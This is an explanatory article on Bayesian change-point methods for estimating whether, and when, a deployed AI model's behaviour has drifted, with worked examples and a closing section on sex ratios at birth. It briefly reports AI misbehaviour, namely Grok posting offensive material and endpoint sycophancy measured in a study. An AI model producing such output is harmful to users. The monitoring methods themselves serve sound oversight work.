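# Estimating the probability and start date of drift in a deployed AI model's behaviour

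## What the method estimates and why the date matters

The behaviour of a deployed AI model can change, or drift, while its name and its endpoint (the address through which a provider serves it to users) stay the same. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, lists tracking unforeseen outputs and drift as one purpose of monitoring after release, and detecting drift as an open difficulty. One way to detect drift comes from change-point analysis, a branch of statistics. An observer records the model's behaviour over time, then computes the probability that it has left its usual level and, if it has, a range of dates within which the change began.

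Suppose an operator runs a customer-service assistant on a provider's model. Every morning the operator sends the model the same 200 prompts and counts the bad answers by a fixed rule. Over the first twelve days the counts are 7, 9, 8, 6, 10, 8, 7, 11, 5, 9, 8 and 7. Over the next eight they are 12, 10, 14, 13, 11, 15, 13 and 14. The operator wants to know whether the model has changed and, if so, when the change began.

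*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes DailyBench, a project that ran a fixed benchmark on five language models four times a day. The project stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

The operator's behaviour score is a number that the operator computes from the model's outputs at regular intervals, in this case the share of bad answers among the 200. *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) describes the general version, in which every completed interaction gets a score and the distribution of scores changes at an unknown time. On this view, whether the system still behaves as it did matters more to an operator than whether a given answer is good.

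The baseline is the level and normal variation of the score when the model has not drifted. Suppose the operator knows from a long stable period that 4% of the answers are bad, an average of 8 a day. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so an unchanged model can handle a prompt well one day and badly the next. If each answer goes wrong independently with a probability of 4%, the daily count will fall between 3 and 13 on about nineteen days in twenty. Nobody can interpret a rise without a range like this. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, imagines a study in which the rate of misaligned answers rises from 0.4% to 0.9%, and asks how much two runs of an unchanged model would have differed. On 200 prompts, that is a rise from about one bad answer to about two.

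Drift is a lasting departure of the score from its baseline. A model has drifted if it gives about 14 bad answers a day from some day onwards, but not if it gives 15 on a single day. The change counts as drift whether or not anyone intended it or suffers from it. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) uses "behavioral drift" more narrowly, for unintended changes that can violate what an application expects. *RADE* (2026), a framework for running language models safely, points out that an update can also improve outcomes, so the wider definition is safer for detection. Under it, a fall to 2% bad answers would also be drift. An operator who cares only about rises can specify that direction in advance, and drift in that direction is then called an imbalance, a term from work on sex ratios at birth. The onset, which statisticians call the change point, is the first day on which the drift is present.

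### From counts to probabilities

The calculation needs priors, which are probabilities chosen before any counts are included. *Sequential Bayesian Monitoring for Recoverable and Drifting Processes* (2026) requires priors for the change point and for the behaviour of the process before and after it. In this example, the operator assumes a 1% chance that a drift began during the twenty days, with every day equally likely to be the start, and that 7% of a drifted model's answers would be bad.

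On those assumptions, the twenty counts are about 1,700 times more probable if a drift occurred than if none did. This ratio is called the Bayes factor. Combined with the prior of 1%, using the formulas in the next section, it gives a posterior probability of drift (the probability after taking the counts into account) of about 94.5%. An operator who thought drift was less common, and started from a prior of 0.1%, would get 63% from the same counts.

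The same calculation gives a probability for each possible onset day. Given that a drift occurred, day 13 is the most likely onset, at 40%, followed by day 15 at 29% and day 14 at 19%. Days 12 to 16 have a combined probability of almost 97%, and no shorter run of days reaches 95%, so they form the 95% credible interval for the onset. *A Latent Variable Model for Response Times with Individual-Specific Change-Points* (2026), which looks for the point where a respondent's pace changes, builds its sets of probable positions in much the same way, adding the most probable first until their total probability reaches the chosen level. It reports the probability that no change occurred separately.

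The trusting operator, whose probability of drift is 63%, gets the same interval for the start date, days 12 to 16, because the interval is calculated assuming that drift occurred. Someone who reads only the interval can therefore believe the drift has been dated precisely when there may have been no drift.

Most monitoring tests produce a p-value, which is different from all of these figures. On day 18 the operator counted 15 bad answers. If the model had not changed, the chance of 15 or more would be about 1.5%, which is that day's p-value. It is the probability of data at least this extreme given no drift, whereas the posterior is the probability of drift given the data. So a p-value of 1.5% does not mean a 98.5% chance that the model has changed. An operator who checked every morning for a year should expect five or six such days even if the model never changed.

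### What a date adds to an alarm

Tests can show that a model changed but give little idea when. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) ran conversations with a simulated user who voiced delusions or conspiracy theories, and graded each reply for behaviours such as sycophancy or pushback. They tested OpenAI's ChatGPT-5 endpoint in early October 2025 and compared the results with those of an earlier benchmark, which had used the same 14 opening prompts in mid-August. In August the endpoint showed roughly ten times more negative behaviour than positive, but by October positive behaviour exceeded negative by about the same factor. ChatGPT-4o changed little between the two tests, so a difference in test set-up is unlikely to explain the ChatGPT-5 result.

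So the behaviour changed at some point within a period of about seven weeks. Anyone who had used the endpoint for research or a product in September could not tell whether they had got the old behaviour or the new one.

An older comparison of GPT-4's behaviour is weaker evidence of silent change than is sometimes claimed. *Test Before You Deploy* reports that the share of GPT-4's code that ran directly fell from 52% to 10% between March and June 2023 "without any version change". But Chauvin and colleagues note that the comparison was between two explicitly different versions, so the date of the change was never in doubt.

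The first use of an onset date is to find the cause. In April 2026, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced complaints about a decline in its coding tool to three changes. On 4 March the company lowered the default reasoning effort, a setting for how long the model thinks before it answers. On 26 March it shipped a caching change with a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning. On 16 April it added an instruction about brevity to the system prompt, the standing text that precedes a user's messages. Each change affected a different part of the traffic on a different schedule, so the combined effect looked like a broad and inconsistent decline. At first the company could not tell the complaints from normal variation in feedback, and its internal tests did not reproduce the problem. An estimated onset near 26 March, with a credible interval of a few days,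 would have pointed the engineers to the caching change.

However, only a score that measured the affected behaviour could have supplied that date. The caching bug appeared in sessions that had sat idle for more than an hour, and none of the three changes affected the API, which other companies' software uses to call the model. An operator sending 200 single prompts through the API every morning would not have detected any of them.

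An earlier episode shows that a model's behaviour can start to drift well after the fault that causes it. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* reports that a routing error began on 5 August 2025 and at first sent 0.8% of requests for the model Sonnet 4 to the wrong servers. A routine load-balancing change on 29 August increased the misrouting, which reached 16% of requests in the worst hour, on 31 August. Complaints spiked on the 29th, but the company did not immediately connect them with that day's change. A behaviour score would probably also have dated the drift to the 29th. That would have been the right day to investigate, although the routing error had begun more than three weeks earlier. Two further faults came from deployments on 25 and 26 August. If the estimated start date had been an interval of several days, engineers could not have used it to tell which deployment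 was at fault and would have had to try undoing each in turn.

The second use is to decide which outputs need review. When xAI's chatbot Grok began posting offensive material in July 2025, the company traced the fault to an update made at about 11 pm Pacific time on 7 July and said that the update was live for 16 hours, as quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. Those times limit which posts a reviewer has to check. An outside operator, who lacks xAI's deployment records, has to estimate when the change began. In the 200-prompt case, if the model drifted, there is about a 1% chance that the drift began before day 12. If the assistant gives customers 5,000 answers a day, the operator can start the review at day 12 and skip the 55,000 earlier answers, although about 4% of those will be bad even without drift. The answers from days 12 to 16 may or may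 not come from the drifted model, but those from day 17 onwards almost certainly do.

An estimate is often the only date outsiders have for a change in a model's behaviour. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) defines a silent update as a change without any disclosure that links it to a named version and an effective date. The method can estimate an approximate date for such a change, but it cannot identify the version.

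### What can have changed

"The model has changed" is loose language, since users meet a whole system and any part of it can move the score.

- The weights, which are the numbers that a model learns in training. Providers retrain them, store them at lower precision to save money, or replace them altogether. By Abraham and Bucknall's count, DeepSeek's endpoint name deepseek-chat stayed the same through ten documented releases in nineteen months.
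- The system prompt. In one of Anthropic's evaluations, the brevity instruction of 16 April cost two of its models 3%.
- Settings such as the amount of reasoning. Kaplan fine-tuned a small reasoning model on medical advice, some of it harmful. Even with three-quarters of the advice harmful, its answers looked no worse than those of a model that had trained on correct advice alone. With reasoning switched off, the same weights gave steadily worse answers as the harmful share grew. An operator who turns reasoning off to save money could therefore see a drift begin that day, from a change in the weights made long before.
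- Serving software, which includes routing, caches and compilers.
- Hardware. Anthropic runs its models on three kinds of chip, and one of the August 2025 faults, which put stray Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, arose only on the servers that use Google's.
- Tools, retrieved documents and safety filters. Microsoft's Azure applies a content filter by default to OpenAI's models that OpenAI's own API does not.
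- The users, who adapt to earlier answers and whose make-up shifts over time, as Xie stresses.

An alarm alone does not distinguish between these. Chauvin and colleagues concede this for their own test and argue that providers should disclose any systematic change, whatever its source. That seems a fair demand on providers, but the operator still has to search for the cause, starting from the estimated date. Public records offer limited help. Abraham and Bucknall found release notes at eight of nine providers, but these record new launches and prices far more reliably than changes in the behaviour of an existing model. Only two of the nine publish a list of which dated version each general model name currently points to.

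### Changes in the model and changes in its inputs

The users on that list are a special case, because they can change a score even when no part of the system has changed. In *Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models*, Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues (2026) present the consensus of an expert group hosted by the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency. They write X for a model's inputs and y for the outcome it predicts, and distinguish three kinds of drift by which probability differs between two batches of data. The last column of the table below applies their scheme to the operator's case.

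| Kind of drift | What differs | Clinical example | Nearest equivalent for the operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate | The inputs, P(X) | A speech model from one region meets other accents | Customers ask different questions |
| Target | The outcomes, P(y) | Pneumonia rates rise in the COVID-19 pandemic | The grader starts to label answers differently |
| Concept | The outcome for a given input, P(y given X) | A new guideline moves a diagnostic threshold | The same prompts get different answers |

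Rotalinti and colleagues treat covariate and target drift as changes in the data, and concept drift as a change in the model. These categories fit language models imperfectly, because their typical device stays fixed while hospitals and patients change. Here, the operator's 200 prompts are fixed and the provider may be changing the model. A provider's update is closest to concept drift, in which they include a manufacturer's change to a device's decision threshold.

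The distinction matters when an operator scores live conversations instead of a fixed set. Suppose the model gives bad answers to 21% of difficult questions and 1% of easy ones. If 15% of customers' questions are difficult, the overall rate is 4%. If a new product confuses people and the difficult share doubles to 30%, the rate becomes 7%. This is the rise the operator was looking for, but the model has not changed. A change-point calculation on live traffic would date this drift correctly, and the operator would then look for a nonexistent fault at the provider.

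The main reason to repeat the same prompts is to rule out a change in the requests as the explanation. *RADE* recommends testing every update on two sets, a persistent one and a fresh one with a shifted mix of requests. On the persistent set, it measures the share of requests for which the system's choice of action, such as answering or declining, differs between consecutive versions. A change on this set comes from the system. A drop in performance that appears only on the fresh set suggests that the new requests are harder.

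Fixed prompts hold constant only what the operator sends. If the assistant searches the web before answering, the pages it finds are also inputs, and they change daily. Rotalinti and colleagues cite a case in which the inputs changed but the patients did not. A software update to mammography equipment subtly altered the images, and an unchanged breast-screening AI began recalling three times as many women. For such cases, they suggest checking first whether performance has really fallen, then whether the population or the measurement has changed, and last whether the labels have changed. They present these checks as a way to rank likely causes rather than prove one. When several kinds of drift occur together, working out how much each contributed remains an open problem.

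## How the probability and the onset date are computed

A single calculation gives both the probability of drift and the range of onset dates. It compares the observed counts with the counts expected for each possible onset day. The example here uses a shorter record with a larger jump than the last one, so the whole calculation fits in a small table.

### The model

Suppose the record covers n days. Let M be 1 if a drift began during those days and 0 otherwise. If M is 1, let k be the onset, so that day k and every later day come from the drifted model. Some authors, including Eckley, Fearnhead and Killick in *Analysis of Changepoint Models*, instead label a change by the last day of the old behaviour, so their dates fall one day earlier.

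The operator chooses two priors. The first, q, is the probability that M is 1. The second is a list, π₁ to πₙ, in which πₖ is the probability that the onset is day k, given that a drift occurred. These probabilities add up to 1.

The operator also needs a distribution for the daily count. If the model answers each of N prompts badly with probability p, independently of the others, the probability of exactly x bad answers is binomial:

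P(x) = C(N, x) × p^x × (1 − p)^(N − x)

Here C(N, x) is the number of ways to choose which x of the N prompts go wrong. The rate p is p₀ before the onset and p₁ from the onset onward. For now, the operator knows both rates.

### From daily counts to the Bayes factor

Take one day, i, with xᵢ bad answers. Dividing the probability of that count at the drifted rate by its probability at the baseline rate gives the day's likelihood ratio. C(N, x) appears in both and cancels:

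rᵢ = (p₁ / p₀)^xᵢ × ((1 − p₁) / (1 − p₀))^(N − xᵢ)

Now compare a drift that began on day k with no drift at all. Before day k both accounts use the rate p₀, so those days have a ratio of 1 and drop out. From day k on, each day contributes its own ratio. If the days are independent, the likelihood ratio for an onset on day k is the product:

Lₖ = rₖ × rₖ₊₁ × … × rₙ

The operator does not know k. The probability of the data given a drift is therefore an average over the possible onsets, weighted by the prior. Dividing by the probability of the data given no drift leaves the Bayes factor:

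BF = π₁L₁ + π₂L₂ + … + πₙLₙ

The odds of drift after the data are the odds before the data multiplied by this number. As a probability:

P(drift given data) = q × BF / (1 − q + q × BF)

Bayes' rule also gives the posterior probability of each onset, given that a drift occurred:

P(onset k given drift and data) = πₖLₖ / BF

This last formula does not contain the prior q, so the trusting and suspicious operators got the same interval for the start date. An operator multiplies the two posteriors to get the probability that a drift occurred and began on day k.

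Eckley and colleagues derive the same results in a more general form that works for any distribution of scores. The Bayes factor is older than change-point analysis. Kass and Raftery (1995), in *Bayes Factors*, trace it to a 1935 paper by Harold Jeffreys. Jeffreys's version measured support for the null hypothesis, which here would be no drift, so a large value meant the opposite of what it means in these formulas.

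### A ten-day example

The operator sends 200 prompts a day. The baseline rate is 5% bad answers, or 10 a day, and a drifted model would give 10%, or 20 a day. The daily counts of bad answers over ten days are 9, 11, 8, 12, 10, 13, 16, 19, 17 and 21. Each day is equally likely to be the onset, so every πₖ is 0.1.

Day 7, with 16 bad answers, shows how the ratios work. The probability of exactly 16 bad answers is 2.06% at a rate of 5% and 6.44% at a rate of 10%. The ratio is 3.13, so the count is about three times more probable if the model has drifted. Each additional bad answer multiplies a day's ratio by 2.11. The ratio is above 1 on days with 15 or more bad answers, which count as evidence for drift, and below 1 on days with 14 or fewer, which count against it.

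The easiest way to fill in the table is to start at day 10 and work upwards, multiplying by one more daily ratio at each step.

| Day | Bad answers | Day's ratio, r | Ratio for an onset on this day, L | Posterior probability of this onset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 0.0168 | 0.0015 | under 0.01% |
| 2 | 11 | 0.0747 | 0.0885 | under 0.01% |
| 3 | 8 | 0.0079 | 1.18 | under 0.01% |
| 4 | 12 | 0.158 | 149 | 0.1% |
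| 5 | 10 | 0.0354 | 946 | 0.7% |
| 6 | 13 | 0.333 | 26,721 | 19.8% |
| 7 | 16 | 3.13 | 80,248 | 59.6% |
| 8 | 19 | 29.5 | 25,614 | 19.0% |
| 9 | 17 | 6.61 | 869 | 0.6% |
| 10 | 21 | 131 | 131 | 0.1% |

The ten values of L add up to about 134,680. Each has a prior weight of 0.1, so the Bayes factor is about 13,470. With a 1% prior probability of drift, the prior odds are 1 to 99. Multiplying by the Bayes factor gives odds of 136 to 1, or a posterior probability of 99.3%. The posterior probability would be 50% if the prior were about 1 in 13,500.

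Day 7 has 60% of the posterior probability for the onset date, and days 6 to 8 together have 98%. Day 6 is a third as likely as day 7 because the two onset dates differ only in whether the drifted or the baseline rate applied on day 6, and that day's count of 13 is three times as probable at the baseline rate.

An operator can check the total by working forwards. A starts at 0, and each day the operator adds 1 to A and multiplies the result by that day's ratio. After day 6, A is 0.347. The next four values are 4.22, 153.8, 1,024 and 134,679, and the last matches the sum of the column. The operator can also use this method to update the Bayes factor every morning without going back through the record.

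The multiplication can fail on long records. The ratio is about 0.035 on an average undrifted day, so after roughly seven stable months L₁ is smaller than the smallest number that ordinary software can store in full precision. Adding logarithms instead avoids this. In this example, the natural logarithm of a day's ratio is 0.747 times the count, minus 10.81.

### Why the best day's ratio is not the Bayes factor

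The largest ratio, 80,248 for day 7, overstates the strength of the evidence about sixfold, because nobody had named that day in advance. The average corrects for the operator having searched ten days.

Tests that do use the maximum have to account for the search in their threshold. Eckley and colleagues describe the standard likelihood-ratio test, which finds the best-fitting rates for every possible split of the record and takes the best split. The usual theory for setting a threshold does not apply to change points, so the test needs a specially derived one.

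The maximum is a reasonable way to pick a single date once something else has raised the alarm. *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) uses it to monitor a predictive model. The paper's method turns each outcome into a p-value, and these p-values should be spread evenly between 0 and 1 while the model's stated probabilities are accurate. After an alarm, it computes a Bayes factor for the p-values that follow each possible split, comparing an even spread with an unknown one, and chooses the split with the largest factor. In the ten-day example, choosing the maximum would also give day 7, but the result would leave out the 40% probability that the true onset was another day.

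### The prior over dates

A uniform prior is the usual default. *Objective Bayesian Analysis for Change Point Problems* (2017) derives it as the prior that reflects minimal information when the number of changes is known. It also fits a simple model in which drift has the same small chance of starting each day. If that chance is 1 in 1,000, the chance that drift starts within ten days is about 1%, and the ten dates are almost equally likely.

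But an operator often knows more than this. Suppose the provider announced an infrastructure change on day 8, and the operator gives that day half of the prior and splits the rest equally among the other nine days. The Bayes factor rises to about 18,900. Day 8's share of the onset posterior rises from 19% to 68%, and day 7 has 24%. The counts on days 6 and 7 are not far enough from either rate to outweigh a strong prior on the date. An operator who wants to use the estimated date as evidence against the provider's announced change should therefore not include that change in the prior.

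Berlind, Cappello and Madrid Padilla (2025), in *A Bayesian framework for change-point detection with uncertainty quantification*, build the credible set by adding dates, from most to least probable, until their total probability reaches the chosen level. In the twenty-day example, days 7 and 6 total 79%, and adding day 8 brings the total to 98%, so the 95% credible set is days 6 to 8.

*Bayesian variance change point detection with credible sets* (2022) points out that the 95% set need not be a run of consecutive days. If the operator were certain that the provider deployed nothing on day 7, that day's prior would be zero. Days 6 and 8 would then share 96% of the posterior almost equally, and the 95% set would contain both of them but not day 7. The operator should then report the two dates, because an interval from day 6 to day 8 would include a date that the operator had ruled out.

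### When the rates are unknown

We can't know in advance that a drifted model will give exactly 10% bad answers, and the baseline rate is only an estimate, so we give each rate its own prior and average over those priors.

The convenient choice is a beta distribution, a family of curves over the numbers from 0 to 1 with two parameters, a and b. They act roughly like a bad answers and b good ones that the operator has already seen. Averaging the binomial formula over this prior gives the beta-binomial distribution for one day's count:

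P(x) = C(N, x) × B(a + x, b + N − x) / B(a, b)

B is the beta function. For whole numbers, B(a, b) = (a − 1)! × (b − 1)! / (a + b − 1)!, so the operator needs only factorials to compute it.

Several days that share one unknown rate need some care. Multiplying their separate beta-binomial probabilities would give each day a fresh rate of its own, which is a different model. The operator should instead add up the days. If a stretch of the record contains T answers, of which X are bad, its probability is B(a + X, b + T − X) / B(a, b), apart from factors that cancel later. Write G₀ for this quantity with the baseline prior and G₁ for the same quantity with the drifted prior. The ratio for an onset on day k is then:

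Lₖ = G₀(days before k) × G₁(days from k on) / G₀(all days)

As before, the operator then takes the weighted average of these ratios, multiplies the prior odds by it and divides up the onset posterior. Shen and Zhang (2012), in *Change-point model on nonhomogeneous Poisson processes with application in copy number profiling*, derived a closely related formula to find where the number of copies of a stretch of DNA changes in tumour cells. Their data are a sequence of yes-or-no results, each recording whether a DNA fragment came from the tumour or from a healthy sample, so the statistical problem is the same as for a sequence of good and bad answers.

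The same data give weaker evidence of drift when the rates are unknown. The table compares the results under three sets of assumptions, using the same ten counts and the same 1% prior probability of drift.

| What the operator knows about the rates | Bayes factor | Posterior probability of drift | Onset on day 7 | Onset on days 6 to 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline exactly 5%, drifted exactly 10% | 13,470 | 99.3% | 60% | 98% |
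| Baseline from 4,000 earlier answers, drifted rate only roughly | 500 | 84% | 45% | 89% |
| Nothing about either rate | 2 | 2% | 40% | 84% |

In the middle row, the operator has records from twenty earlier days, with 200 bad answers out of 4,000, so the baseline prior has a = 200 and b = 3,800. The drifted prior has a = 2 and b = 18, which gives an average of 10% and puts 95% of its weight between about 1% and 26%. In the bottom row, both priors are uniform (a = b = 1), so every rate from 0 to 100% is equally likely. That row omits an onset on day 1, which would leave no earlier days for comparison.

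The fall from 99.3% to 2% has two causes. The first is that the operator in the bottom row has no independent knowledge of the baseline. Over the ten days, 136 of 2,000 answers were bad, a rate of 6.8%. That total is already suspicious to someone who knows that the normal rate is 5%, but someone who doesn't know this can suppose that the rate was 6.8% all along and that, by chance, some low days came at the start and some high ones at the end.

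The other cause is the vague prior on the drifted rate, which gives as much weight to a failure rate of 60% as to one of 10%. Most of the rates it covers predict counts very different from those observed, and the Bayes factor averages over those poor predictions too. Eckley and colleagues warn that vague priors tend to favour the conclusion that nothing changed, and that as a prior becomes infinitely spread out, the probability of no change goes to 1 whatever the data. A uniform prior therefore makes a real drift hard to detect here, even though it may look like the cautious choice.

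Not knowing the rates affects the estimated onset date much less than the probability of drift. With neither rate known, day 7 is still the most likely onset, though the 95% set grows from three days to six (days 4 to 9). The difference arises because the date depends on where the counts change relative to one another, while the probability depends heavily on what the operator expected beforehand.

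An operator should collect a baseline before it is needed and set a realistic range for the size of a drift. If this information is unavailable, Eckley and colleagues suggest either placing a further prior on parameters such as a and b or choosing the values that best fit the record. Choosing the best-fitting values is quicker, but it does not account for the uncertainty in them.

The beta version also estimates the size of the change. With the middle row's priors and an onset on day 7, the posterior mean of the drifted rate is about 9%, with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. Since the onset is uncertain, Shen and Zhang average such estimates over all possible change points, weighting each by its posterior probability.

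### Replacing the step with a ramp

The calculation so far assumes that the rate jumps overnight. A provider that moves its traffic to a new version over several days would produce something closer to a ramp. Suppose the rate climbs from p₀ to p₁ in w equal daily steps. On day i of the ramp, counting the onset as day 1, the rate is:

p₀ + (p₁ − p₀) × i / w

After w days the rate stays at p₁. The operator computes each day's ratio with that day's rate instead of p₁. The rest of the calculation is the same, except that each possible onset needs its own row of daily ratios, because a day's ratio now depends on how long ago the drift began.

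A five-day ramp can replace the step in the analysis of the same ten counts. With known rates of 5% and 10%, the rate goes through 6%, 7%, 8% and 9% before it reaches 10%. The Bayes factor is about 43,500, roughly three times as high as for the step. The onset posterior moves earlier, with 37% on day 6, 36% on day 5, 18% on day 4 and 7% on day 7. Under the step, days 4 and 5 together had less than 1%.

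The two models give different dates because they define the onset differently. The onset of a ramp is the day the rate first moves, when it has risen by only one percentage point. An engineer looking for the deployment that started a gradual rollout needs that date, but a reviewer who wants to know when most of the damage began may care more about the later date.

An operator who cannot choose between the step and the ramp can treat the shape as another unknown. With equal prior weight on each, the ramp has a posterior probability of 76%. Averaging the two onset posteriors, weighted by the posterior probabilities of the shapes, gives a 95% credible set of days 4 to 8. This is two days wider than the three-day interval from the step alone, which was narrow partly because the operator had assumed a sudden change.

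A straight line is also a strong assumption. Alvarez and Dey instead constrain only the order of the levels, for instance by requiring each to be at least as high as the one before.

A separate probability for "no drift" is useful here because providers replace models and settings at particular moments, and the operator has to decide whether to start an investigation. Some statisticians would drop the question of whether a change occurred and estimate only its size, which could be close to zero, because in their view most series change a little all the time. That approach suits a process with no obvious switch. An operator who prefers it can still get a figure similar to the probability of drift by computing the posterior probability that the change exceeds some size that matters.

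### The early papers and the use of sampling

Berlind and colleagues trace Bayesian change-point analysis back to work by Chernoff and Zacks in 1964. The version closest to the operator's problem is in Smith (1975), *A Bayesian approach to inference about a change-point*, which based the analysis on the posterior probabilities of the possible change points. Smith worked out the details for binomial data, such as counts of bad answers, and for normal data. The paper also included an informal procedure for data that arrive one at a time. In a short note, Smith (1976) acknowledged that Broemeling had published a similar approach in 1974.

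In 1986 Raftery and Akman analysed events scattered through time, such as accidents, whose rate changes at an unknown moment. They covered both estimating when the change occurred and testing whether it did, the two things an operator needs to know. Like many later authors, they used the dates of 191 British coal-mining disasters between 1851 and 1962. The rate fell from about three disasters a year to about one, and the change is estimated to have occurred around 1891.

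All of these calculations rely on integrals that have exact solutions, such as those that a beta prior gives for binomial counts. *Hierarchical Bayesian Analysis of Changepoint Problems* (Carlin, Gelfand and Smith, 1992) showed how to avoid this requirement by using the Gibbs sampler, a form of Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC). A computer draws a long chain of random values for the unknowns, each depending on the one before. It draws each unknown in turn while holding the others fixed, and eventually values appear in proportion to their posterior probabilities. The paper applied the method to changes in regressions, event rates and Markov chains, including some problems that had previously been too difficult to solve.

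Chib (1998), in *Estimation and comparison of multiple change-point models*, extended sampling to models with several changes and gave methods for computing Bayes factors between them. Bayes factors need a separate calculation because they depend on the probability of the data under each model, and a chain that samples from one model's posterior doesn't directly give that probability.

An operator with one possible onset and binomial counts doesn't need any of this, because the exact calculation takes a fraction of a second even for years of data. The ramp is slightly harder when its rates are unknown, because the rate differs on each day of the climb and the beta formula doesn't apply. But there are only three unknowns besides the onset (p₀, p₁ and w), so a computer can do the calculation at each point on a fine grid of their values and add up the results.

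Sampling is not always necessary for several onsets either, although the number of possible combinations grows very fast with the number of changes. Eckley and colleagues give the example of 1,000 observations, which allow 999 positions for a single change but about 2 × 10²³ sets of positions for ten. Fearnhead (2006), in *Exact and efficient Bayesian inference for multiple changepoint problems*, still calculated the posterior exactly by working backwards through the record and reusing the result for each later stretch. The method requires the rates in different stretches to be independent and the probability of each stretch to be computable, either by a formula or numerically. Berlind and colleagues instead combine many single-change models through a fast approximation.

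Sampling becomes worthwhile when those conditions fail. An operator might follow thirty groups of prompts, each with its own baseline, and want to use data from each group to improve the estimates for the others. Or the errors on neighbouring days might be correlated to an unknown degree. Models for these cases can have dozens of unknowns that must be estimated together, which is too many for a grid.

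Even then, the operator does not have to sample the date. *Latent Discrete Parameters*, a chapter of the guide to the Bayesian modelling language Stan, shows how to sum over all possible dates inside the model, so the chain explores only the rates. For each draw of the rates, the operator computes the probability of every date and scales those probabilities to add up to 1, then averages the scaled probabilities over all the draws. The formula in the guide averages before it scales, which counts the fit to the data twice and gives the best-fitting draws too much influence.

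A chain can also stop too early and still produce a plausible answer. Fearnhead found that a well-known 1995 analysis of the coal-mining data had reported the wrong posterior for the number of changes because its chain had not run for long enough. A later run, 25 times as long, gave almost the same posterior as the exact calculation. This risk gives operators good reason to prefer an exact calculation where one is available.

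### Five assumptions

The 99.3% and the three-day interval hold only if the model behind them does. Five assumptions carry most of the weight.

1. The operator knows the baseline level. Every daily ratio has p₀ in it, so an error in p₀ affects all of them in the same direction. A beta prior allows for uncertainty about the level, provided that the earlier record came from the same undrifted model.
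2. Without drift, the level stays constant. The alternative to a drift in these formulas is a single fixed rate for the whole record. A score that wanders slowly or follows a weekly cycle fits neither account.
3. Daily errors are independent. Multiplying the ratios treats each day as fresh evidence. If one cause raises the counts on four days in a row, the product counts it four times. Within a day, the binomial formula makes the same assumption about the 200 answers.
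4. The measurement does not change. The prompts, the grading rule and whoever or whatever applies it must be the same on day 10 as on day 1, since a stricter grader would raise the counts just as a worse model would.
5. There is at most one onset, and the change has the assumed shape. A fault that the provider repairs after three days, or a second drift on top of the first, would need a different set of ratios.

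## The same pairing in estimates of national sex ratios at birth

Demographers have calculated the same two estimates, a probability of imbalance and a range of onset dates, for whole countries. A population normally has 103 to 107 male births for every 100 female births. In recent decades the ratio rose above that range in parts of Asia and Eastern Europe, because couples who wanted sons and small families used prenatal tests and abortion to avoid having daughters. In *Global estimation and scenario-based projections of sex ratio at birth*, Chao, Gerland and colleagues (2021) modelled the ratio in 212 countries and, for 29 of them, estimated whether such an imbalance occurs and in which year it begins. Their 10,835 observations came mainly from birth registers and surveys.

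### The equation

The model describes each country's ratio in each year as:

Θ(c, t) = β(c) × η(c, t) + δ(c) × Ω(c, t)

Θ is the ratio of male to female births in country c and year t. β is the country's normal ratio, which Chao and colleagues call its baseline, and η is a multiplier close to 1 that represents natural fluctuation. δ is 1 if the country has an imbalance at some date and 0 if it never does, so it corresponds to M in the operator's calculation. Ω is the size of the imbalance that year, in extra male births per female birth. For China in 2005, the estimated ratio was 1.179 and the imbalance 0.112. The remaining 1.067 is China's baseline of 1.063, raised by less than half a percent by natural fluctuation.

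The logarithm of the fluctuation η in one year equals a fixed fraction of its value the year before, plus a new random change, so a high ratio can last for a few years and then fade. The operator's formulas had no term for this kind of fluctuation. Adding one makes false alarms less likely when a score fluctuates, but a small, slow imbalance can then be mistaken for fluctuation. Australia's estimated ratio ranged from 1.048 to 1.060 over the twentieth century and after, and the model treats all of that movement as natural.

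In the model, the imbalance has a fixed shape. It starts at zero in the onset year, rises in a straight line to a maximum, stays there for a time and falls in a straight line back to zero. This is the ramp from the last section with a plateau and a descent added. The maximum can't be negative, so the model can detect only a surplus of boys. Each country has its own maximum and its own durations for the rise, plateau and fall, which the model treats as varying around averages shared by all the countries at risk.

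The model gives a register that covers millions of births more weight than a small survey, and it estimates an extra error for surveys and censuses. Chao, Gerland and colleagues (2019) gave India's register special treatment, which they describe in an appendix to *Systematic assessment of the sex ratio at birth for all countries*. The register missed about 6.5% of births in the 1980s, and nobody knows how many of those were girls, so for 1982 they raised the standard error of the logarithm of the ratio from 0.0045 to 0.0744, about sixteen times as large.

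### How the baseline is obtained

The model's first stage uses only data that should be free of sex selection. To find the countries at risk, Chao and colleagues looked for any of three signs:

- a survey in which women under 35 wanted more than 120 boys for every 100 girls;
- at least two observations of more than 130 boys per 100 girls among the last births of women who wanted no more children;
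- published research that reported a preference for sons or a raised ratio.

For the 29 countries that met at least one criterion, they set aside data from after 1970, when sex-selection technology began to spread. They kept all years for every other country.

They then pooled the baselines by region. Each country's baseline varies around its region's, and can move further from it when the country has more data. Australia has registers going back to 1921 and gets a baseline of 1.055, against 1.058 for its region. Zimbabwe has only surveys with large errors, so its baseline of 1.027 stays close to the 1.031 of sub-Saharan Africa. The highest regional baseline is 1.067, in Oceania. The gap between Oceania and sub-Saharan Africa is larger than Taiwan's imbalance at its peak, so using a single world norm of 1.05 would have missed some imbalances and falsely detected others.

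The model assumes that all these baselines are constant over time. In the second stage, Chao and colleagues fixed each national baseline at its first-stage estimate and fitted the rest of the equation to all the data from the 29 countries. They also tried estimating the baseline and the imbalance together, which moved the estimated onset from 1980 to 1985 in China and from 1975 to 1984 in India. The years with inflated ratios had raised the baseline, so the ratio had to rise further before the excess counted as an imbalance.

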